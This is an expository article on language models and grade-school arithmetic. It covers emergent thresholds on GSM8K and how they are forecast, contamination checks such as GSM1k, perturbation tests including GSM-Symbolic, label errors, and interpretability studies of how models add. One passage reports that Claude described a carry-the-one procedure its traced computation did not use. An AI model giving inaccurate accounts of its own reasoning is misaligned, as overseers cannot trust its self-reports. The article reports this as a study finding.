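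Scores on eight of the sets improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. Those four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.

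Models of different sizes did equally well when they had the same loss, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one. Model size alone is therefore a poor basis for forecasting arithmetic ability. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from the scoring. They used smoother measures, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that always gives the first option 100% gets an average of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore argue that an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is no progress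 on the task, and that some of the smooth curves in the Stanford paper show only this kind of change. When they counted only improvements to scores below 0.75, the threshold remained.

This is good evidence against the claim that smoother scoring always removes a threshold. But the check covered only MMLU and C-Eval. GSM8K has no answer options and was scored by exact match, so the *p*ᴸ objection still applies to it. For example, a model that gets each of four steps right 30% of the time solves under 1% of four-step problems.

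The value of 2.2 also can't be carried over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models to losses below it, so someone whose models all had higher losses would not have known where it was.

### Finding the threshold in advance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to solve that problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on GSM8K problems makes its score start to rise at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. The more problems it trains on, the earlier the rise begins. They used this as follows:

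1. They took saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, from different points in its training.
2. They fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of GSM8K data.
3. They estimated the loss at which scores began to rise for each amount.
4. They extended the trend down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

For the third step, they described the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

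score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

*B* is the score before the bend, *A* is the steepness after it, and *E* is the loss at which it occurs. They let *E* depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

and fitted all the constants together. Putting the number of few-shot examples in place of *D* gives the prediction.

The 3-billion-parameter models scored below 3% on GSM8K with few-shot prompting. Always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%, so these scores contained almost no information. Larger OpenLLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, learned to solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues used them to check the prediction, which was within 0.1 of the true loss.

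They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. On GSM8K, the method could predict the bend from models trained with 3.9 times less computing power than the first model past the bend. The figure was 4.3 for MMLU and about 2 for two other tests. The GSM8K result is slightly uncertain because one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed.

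An error of 0.1 in the loss may also be larger than it sounds. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a difficult programming test that Meta's LLaMA 2 models could not do, and estimated that the bend was 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They calculated that reaching that loss would take a LLaMA 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many.

The method predicts where improvement begins but cannot predict with certainty how fast it continues. Still, it applies to the hardest forecasting case, when every available model scores at chance.

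### Predicting scores from cheaper models

Forecasts can reach much further once models have some measurable ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 times less computing power. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which improved steadily even though success on some individual problems did not.

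Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues applied the same idea to GSM8K in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 of the problems. To measure very weak models, they let each model try each problem many times and recorded pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so extra attempts make a weak ability easier to detect.

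They fitted this curve to the cheaper models, where *C* is training computation and the other letters are constants for a given *k*:

−log(pass-at-*k*) = *E*₀ + *C*₀ ÷ *C*^α.

Then they predicted the result of the model that used the most computing power. With 1 or 100 attempts, predictions were reliable as long as some of the other models used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. The typical error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. If the true success rate were 1%, a prediction with that error would fall between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

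The forecast's success is impressive because even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on GSM8K by the usual scoring, as Du and colleagues note. However, the forecast was tested on past results, and the curve can't be extended very far. For single attempts, the fitted *E*₀ was about 2, which would keep the success rate below about 14% (e⁻²) however much computing power went into training. Later models with fewer parameters than the largest Pythia have scored above 90%, using different training data and methods.

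The team also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to the official written solution. The constants in that formula were already stable when fitted to models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, although the predictions were about as accurate as before. This measure is therefore promising for long-range forecasts, at least within one family of models.

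Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that smooth scores don't always make progress predictable on multiple-choice tests. The probability a model gives to the correct option rises predictably with computing power, but the model's score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate. On a set of science questions, the correct option's probability was strongly correlated with computing power for about 90% of questions, but this fell to 40% once the researchers compared it with the wrong options. The Brier score, a continuous measure, didn't restore the correlation, which weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that such a measure is enough. Arithmetic is easier in this respect because the score on a sum doesn't depend on a short list of wrong options.

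*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that scores on individual tasks vary a lot between checkpoints of the same model, especially when the model is small. Averages over several tasks and measures of how well a model predicts the correct text varied less.

### How much warning did arithmetic give?

Ordinary exact-match scores gave very little early sign of the ability. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model did show a real sign of it by scoring 8.4%, with about a thirteenth of the computing power of the model that reached 80%. The next smaller model solved only 18 of 2,000 problems, compared with the one or two expected from guessing, and both results look like zero on a graph running from 0 to 100%.

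Counting correct digits or allowing repeated attempts would have given more warning from the same models' answers. The Pythia results suggest that such measures could have given it at a hundredth of the computing power. But researchers found this in hindsight, on tasks they already knew larger models would learn. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose the right measure for each task without that knowledge. For a word-problem test on which every model was still at chance, the best demonstrated warning is Snell and colleagues' factor of about four in computing power.

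All of these forecasts also assume that developers will keep training and prompting models in the same way. For example, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose with chain-of-thought prompting alone, a gain that no curve of scores against model size could have predicted.

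## How much of the rise was memorised test material?

OpenAI published the GSM8K test problems with their answers in 2021. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so later models may have been trained on the test problems, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without solving the problem, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

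### Why contamination is hard to rule out

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems unaided and remembers the answers to a random share *m* of them. Then

score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*).

Memorised answers raise a model's score only on problems it would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 50% of the problems and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 60%, a gain of ten points. A model that can solve 95% gains only one point from memorising the same share.

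Developers often delete training passages that share long runs of words with a test. This catches exact copies but can miss translations and versions with new names and numbers. Outsiders usually can't see the training text. A developer can also fit a model to a test without copying any of it, by collecting training problems of the same kind or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on it. GSM8K comes with its own training problems, so some familiarity with its style is legitimate.

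### New problems in the old style

The most direct check is to write new problems of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this at the data-labelling company Scale AI. They paid people about $180,000 to write and check a set called GSM1k, and kept it private so that it wouldn't leak into training data too. They matched it to GSM8K as follows:

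1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote an original one of the same length, without using a chatbot. The mix of lengths followed GSM8K's, which the team estimated by counting the calculator notes in the official solutions.
2. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality audit left 1,375.
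3. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, so the team dropped some until the sizes matched as closely as possible. That left 1,205.

Zhang and colleagues then showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and a difference that small could be luck. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either.

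The table gives each model family's gap in percentage points (the GSM8K score minus the GSM1k score). A negative gap means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model family | Models tested | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi (01.AI) | 2 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| CodeLlama (Meta) | 11 | −0.7 | 4.5 |
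| Gemma (Google) | 4 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | 10 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 3 | −1.1 | 2.5 |
| DBRX (Databricks) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −2.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −3.8 | 0.6 |

The gap for any single model is uncertain. With sets of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of three or four points. The gap also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with solved examples that didn't come from GSM8K, the gap for Phi-2 shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4. They put more weight on patterns within a model family, and singled out Phi and Mistral because nearly every version and size did better on the old problems.

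Memorised test questions explain very little of the rise for the best models. OpenAI's best system of 2021 scored 55% on a sample of GSM8K. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on unpublished problems. Training on similar problems, which is different from memorising the test, may still account for much of GPT-4o's score, as it certainly does for small models trained on synthetic copies of the task.

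Even the models with large gaps had learned to solve new problems. Phi-2 got 50.4% of GSM1k right, close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' small gaps. These models may reason well enough that remembering a few answers makes no difference, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports the first explanation, since a model that can solve 92% of the problems would gain only four points from remembering half the answers. A small gap therefore isn't evidence of clean training data.

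### Did the models recognise the test?

A model that has read the test should find its text less surprising. For each model, Zhang and colleagues computed the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test problems,

(1/*c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *c* is the number of characters and the *x*ᵢ are the tokens. Dividing by characters makes models with different tokenisers comparable.

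Models that gave the test a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is modest, with a *p*-value of 0.03. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as *r*², which would mean a much stronger relationship.) This suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K, but several exceptions show that memorisation isn't the whole explanation:

- Mixtral 8x22B gave the test the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were nearly the same.
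- A Mistral model trained with Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, but gave the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model leaked information about the right chains of reasoning.
- The Llemma models gave the test a high probability but had almost no gap. Their training data is public and contains a very small number of GSM8K problems.

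### One irrelevant sentence

GSM1k shows how far a score falls on new problems, but not what a model was relying on. Perturbation tests investigate this by changing known problems in a controlled way. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from the GSM8K training set and added an irrelevant sentence to each. They varied the sentence to make 58,052 versions, called GSM-IC, and tested OpenAI models on 4,000 of them.

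In one problem, Maria buys soap that costs $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months. She needs six bars for a year, which cost $48, and code-davinci-002 got this right. Shi and colleagues then added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. The model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the irrelevant number, but it no longer accounted for each bar lasting two months.

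The model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered ones. It got every version right for only six of the 100 problems. A majority vote over 20 attempts raised accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1%. Without a vote, telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

Part of the fall may have occurred because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods had solved. A model may get some of these right only sometimes, so any change in wording gives it another chance to fail. The content of the added sentence also mattered. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was about something unrelated, such as a person's shoe size, and 63.1% when it fitted the story.

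Two years later, for *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems in which they could precisely control the distracting material. This material still affected which steps models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models less easily distracted, including on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

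### Changed names, numbers and clauses

The best-known perturbation test is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one.

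They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The version with two extra clauses lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

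The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
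| Gemma 2 27B (instruction-tuned) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They found more support for this when they put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, into the prompt. Although these examples showed the correct steps, most models still did about as badly on GSM-NoOp as without them.

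Some columns support this conclusion better than others. New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o. Extra clauses add steps where a model can make a mistake, so scores in the third column would fall even for a model that reasons. The drop caused by the irrelevant clause is much stronger evidence, because that clause leaves the required calculation unchanged.

### The statistical objections

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) accepted that scores fell on GSM-NoOp, where the drop was statistically significant for every model. They objected to the claims about new names and numbers.

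Mirzadeh and colleagues had made much of the way scores varied across the 50 versions of the test. But if a model solves each of 100 problems with probability *p*, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of

√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.79, about Gemma 2 9B's rate, this is 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by well over the roughly 12 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for this model. The reported variation is therefore not evidence of fragile reasoning.

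The score on the 100 original problems is just as uncertain. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because the published table gives the base models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts. Across all the models, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a real decline.

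The new numbers were also larger. One original problem has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and its template draws all three numbers from 5 to 100. Tests of bare addition suggested that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5 mini's score by 4.5 points on this template, compared with its overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B the estimate was only 0.8 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so they objected to treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. They also checked the sums that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four sums per problem, that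 difference would explain only about two points of the model's eight-point fall.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again, which gave them the result for every question. They fitted this equation for each model:

log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*V* + *b*₂γ + *u*.

*P* is the chance of a correct answer, and *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. *u* accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. γ measures how large the numbers are, and is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of those written in digits. For the problem about Oliver's kiwis, γ is log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4.

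Without the γ term, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. Adding it removed the effect for four of them. The numbers in the new problems were larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. The remaining causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2 no longer did worse when it wrote a Python program to do the sums, which suggests that its arithmetic was poor. For Gemma 2 9B and a mathematics model called Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

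The 100 original problems are too few to detect a fall of two or three points reliably, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. But the GSM-Symbolic results can't support a general claim that language models don't reason.

Another test found that changing the numbers had a much larger effect. *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite GSM8K problems with new values, and GPT-4o's own score fell from 93.7% to 75.7%. On Apple's templates, the same model lost only 0.1 points. Errors in the new problems may explain part of the difference. People checked 100 of the GSM8K cases and found errors in eight, such as negative values for quantities that should have been positive. Apple's team had written conditions into each template to prevent such errors.

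### The same tests on newer models

The problems with irrelevant clauses gave the strongest evidence against the models, but Apple did not release that part of the data. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes an attempt to rebuild that data in March of that year. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 945 problems, which GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself then answered. At first, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024.

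But many of the clauses were ambiguous. In one, reviewers later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a sensible reader might well take into account. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-4o was also in Apple's test, where it lost 32 points. If it can ignore clearly irrelevant clauses, much of that loss may have come from clauses that seemed relevant. An unneeded number can seem relevant because school problems rarely include one without a reason.

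This explanation has limits. A filter that keeps only the clauses one model labels clearly irrelevant may also favour clauses that other models handle easily, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a fall of a few points. Some of Apple's published examples also show fairly clear mistakes. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

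Reasoning models had nevertheless become much more robust. Even in 2024, o1-preview scored 94.0% on the problems with two extra clauses, compared with 96.0% on the originals. By 2026, scores no longer fell sharply when problems included irrelevant clauses, provided the clauses were clear.

### Contamination in studies of training methods

Contamination can also mislead researchers comparing training methods. In 2025, several studies reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning even when the rewards were random or wrong. This was surprising because a random reward carries no information about which solutions are right.

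*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that most of these results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and rarely carried over to others such as Llama. The tests were the competition sets MATH-500, AMC and AIME, not GSM8K, and Qwen2.5's training text probably contained some of their problems. If a model has already memorised the answers, almost any further training may make it more likely to produce them, and the higher score then looks like better reasoning.

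To test this, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have read. On these problems, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement beyond the original model's abilities. Bare arithmetic has an advantage here over word problems and competition questions because a computer can generate unlimited new sums with answers that are certain to be right.

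### Wrong labels near the top

As scores approach 100%, mistakes in the test itself become a larger share of the remaining errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors. Those problems could explain only a small share of a model's errors when it scores 50%, but more than half of them when it scores 97%.

Suppose that 22 of the 1,319 test problems have wrong answers on file and that two models lose credit on all of them. If the first model also fails on 4 sound problems and the second on 16, their published scores would be 98.0% and 97.1%. These look almost the same, although the second model makes four times as many real mistakes. Contamination can even raise a score through a wrong label, since a model that has read the faulty official solution to the problem about Tina's sodas is more likely to give the wrong answer that earns credit.

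Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, producing "platinum" versions that include GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned GSM8K test set. Tests on these benchmarks showed that the leading models of the time still made genuine mistakes on elementary word problems and failed consistently on some kinds of problem. Label errors had hidden this, because people could blame the last few wrong answers on a faulty test. For anyone who needs a model to be right every time, those last few failures matter most.

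### When GSM8K stopped separating the best models

According to Zhang and colleagues, the top models' reported scores were above 95% by June 2024. A few months later, Mirzadeh and colleagues published scores on the full GSM8K test set of 95.2% for GPT-4o, 95.1% for o1-mini and 94.9% for o1-preview. Chance can move such a score by about a point in either direction, so these differences are too small to rank the three models.

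o1-preview was better at reasoning than GPT-4o, beating it by six points on the problems with two extra clauses and by 14 on those with an irrelevant clause. The full version of o1 also scored far higher than GPT-4o on the AIME exam. GSM8K therefore stopped distinguishing between the best models during 2024, just as reinforcement learning on checkable answers began to produce large gains on harder mathematics.

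Faulty problems in GSM8K limit scores to about 98%, so the leading models of 2024 had only about three points left to gain. The test still distinguishes between small models, and between models that have to answer without writing out their steps.

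## How does a model add, and why do long sums go wrong?

A model that has memorised "36 + 59 = 95" and a model that works it out both output 95, so benchmark scores can't show how a model reaches its answers. To tell the two apart, researchers look at the activations, the numbers a model computes between receiving a sum and giving an answer. Every layer produces a long, unlabelled list of activations for each token. Researchers search these lists for patterns, then alter the activations and check whether the answer changes as they expect.

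Most of this work covers sums so small that each number, including the answer, fits in a single token. The models answer without writing any steps.

### Adding on a dial

One way to store a number is as a point on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters combine a line with several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the number 36 has the same position as 6, 16 and 26, because every ten steps make a full turn. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The formula for the number *a* is

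helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* turns these nine values into activations.

To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, just as nine hours after six o'clock is three o'clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore call the method the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, the circles would give these results:

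| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model needs the other circles because it can't read the last one exactly. Neighbouring numbers on the last circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

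To test whether the model GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum, then replaced its activations for the first number with those the formula gives for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer about 86% as much as inserting GPT-J's own activations for that number did. A formula made of powers of *a*, with no circles, raised it 37% as much.

In GPT-J, attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then build the helix for the sum (layers 14 to 18) and turn it into an answer (layers 19 to 27). Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect, but have not shown, that the model uses the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

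A model can store numbers in an orderly way and still add them wrong. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98.0%.

### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found periodic patterns in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of new sums right. They also read off the model's best guess after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer. A model that recalled a memorised answer would be more likely to jump straight to it.

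When the model added 15 and 93, some parts of it raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8. Zhou and colleagues treated these scores as a sum of waves. Long waves raise the scores of a broad range of numbers around the answer's rough size. Short waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The sum of the five strongest waves peaked at 108.

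They tested this explanation by filtering out some of the waves:

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model made the kinds of mistakes the explanation predicts. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

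Ordinary text seems to teach models this way of storing numbers. A smaller GPT-2 trained only on sums, from random parameters, reached 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number codes from a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that whenever GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got such sums wrong, their answers were off by a multiple of 10. The researchers took this as a hint that these models use the same method, but it's weak evidence, because a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 answers 85, which is also off by 10.

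### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at single neurons, the smallest units of a feed-forward layer, in four models, including GPT-J. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. It responds to 226 − 68, but doesn't distinguish the correct answer, 158, from 159. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even.

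No single rule gives the answer, but their votes add up. In this simplified version for 36 + 59, three rules have one vote each:

| Possible answer | Between 88 and 97 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 90 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 93 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 94 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| **95** | yes | yes | yes | **3** |
| 105 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

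About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to do the calculations. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The drop wasn't larger because the other rules still contributed to the right answer.

Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was a little weaker. The team had expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules covered.

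They also followed the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, and found that the final set of rules formed gradually. This doesn't show whether the ability appears suddenly, because they started with the first saved copy that was already good at arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm and Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is one, but the two accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to odd sums is in effect responding to position on the circle with a period of 2, and one that responds to a range of results is responding to the rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found periodic neurons in GPT-J too. They and Nikankin and colleagues disagree about whether the parts form one organised procedure, which is hard to settle while nobody has isolated the step that combines the two numbers.

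### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the same mixture of rough and exact calculation in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a "replacement model", a term from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, in which a part that is easier to interpret replaces the feed-forward layers and imitates their output. They can then trace which features, or recognisable patterns, in the replacement model activate which others.

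For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

| Path | What it detects in the sum | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Exact | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The exact path is effectively a memorised table of one-digit sums, which most adults also know.

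When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add by itself. A model's description of its mental arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Anthropic also says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce patterns that aren't in the model.

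The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Neither text contains a written sum, so a store of memorised sums would be of little use.

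### Planning before the first step

Word problems also require a solver to decide what to calculate. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* with a small GPT-2 trained only on artificial word problems. They wrote a program to generate the problems, which asked, for instance, how many backpacks were in the classrooms of two schools. To keep the sums easy, they did all the arithmetic modulo 23, so that 17 + 13 = 7.

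The researchers controlled all the training text, so they could rule out contamination. The harder problems had more than 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many for a model of about 100 million parameters to store, and no pattern appeared in both training and testing. The model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. Its training solutions had up to 21 operations, but it could also solve problems that needed 28 or more.

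The problems include quantities that are irrelevant to the question. In one, a solver needs five intermediate quantities to find the number of backpacks at Central High, and can ignore the classrooms at Riverview High. The model almost always left out unnecessary calculations, which requires it to identify the relevant quantities before it writes the first line.

Ye and colleagues looked for this knowledge with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the activations. Using the probes, they could identify which quantities the model would need before it wrote anything, and which quantities depended on which before it had even read the question. No training solution required the model to work out all of those relations.

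A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. But the probes showed some of the model's mistakes before it began to write, which suggests that it did rely on this hidden plan. It's uncertain how far the result extends to large models trained on ordinary text, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

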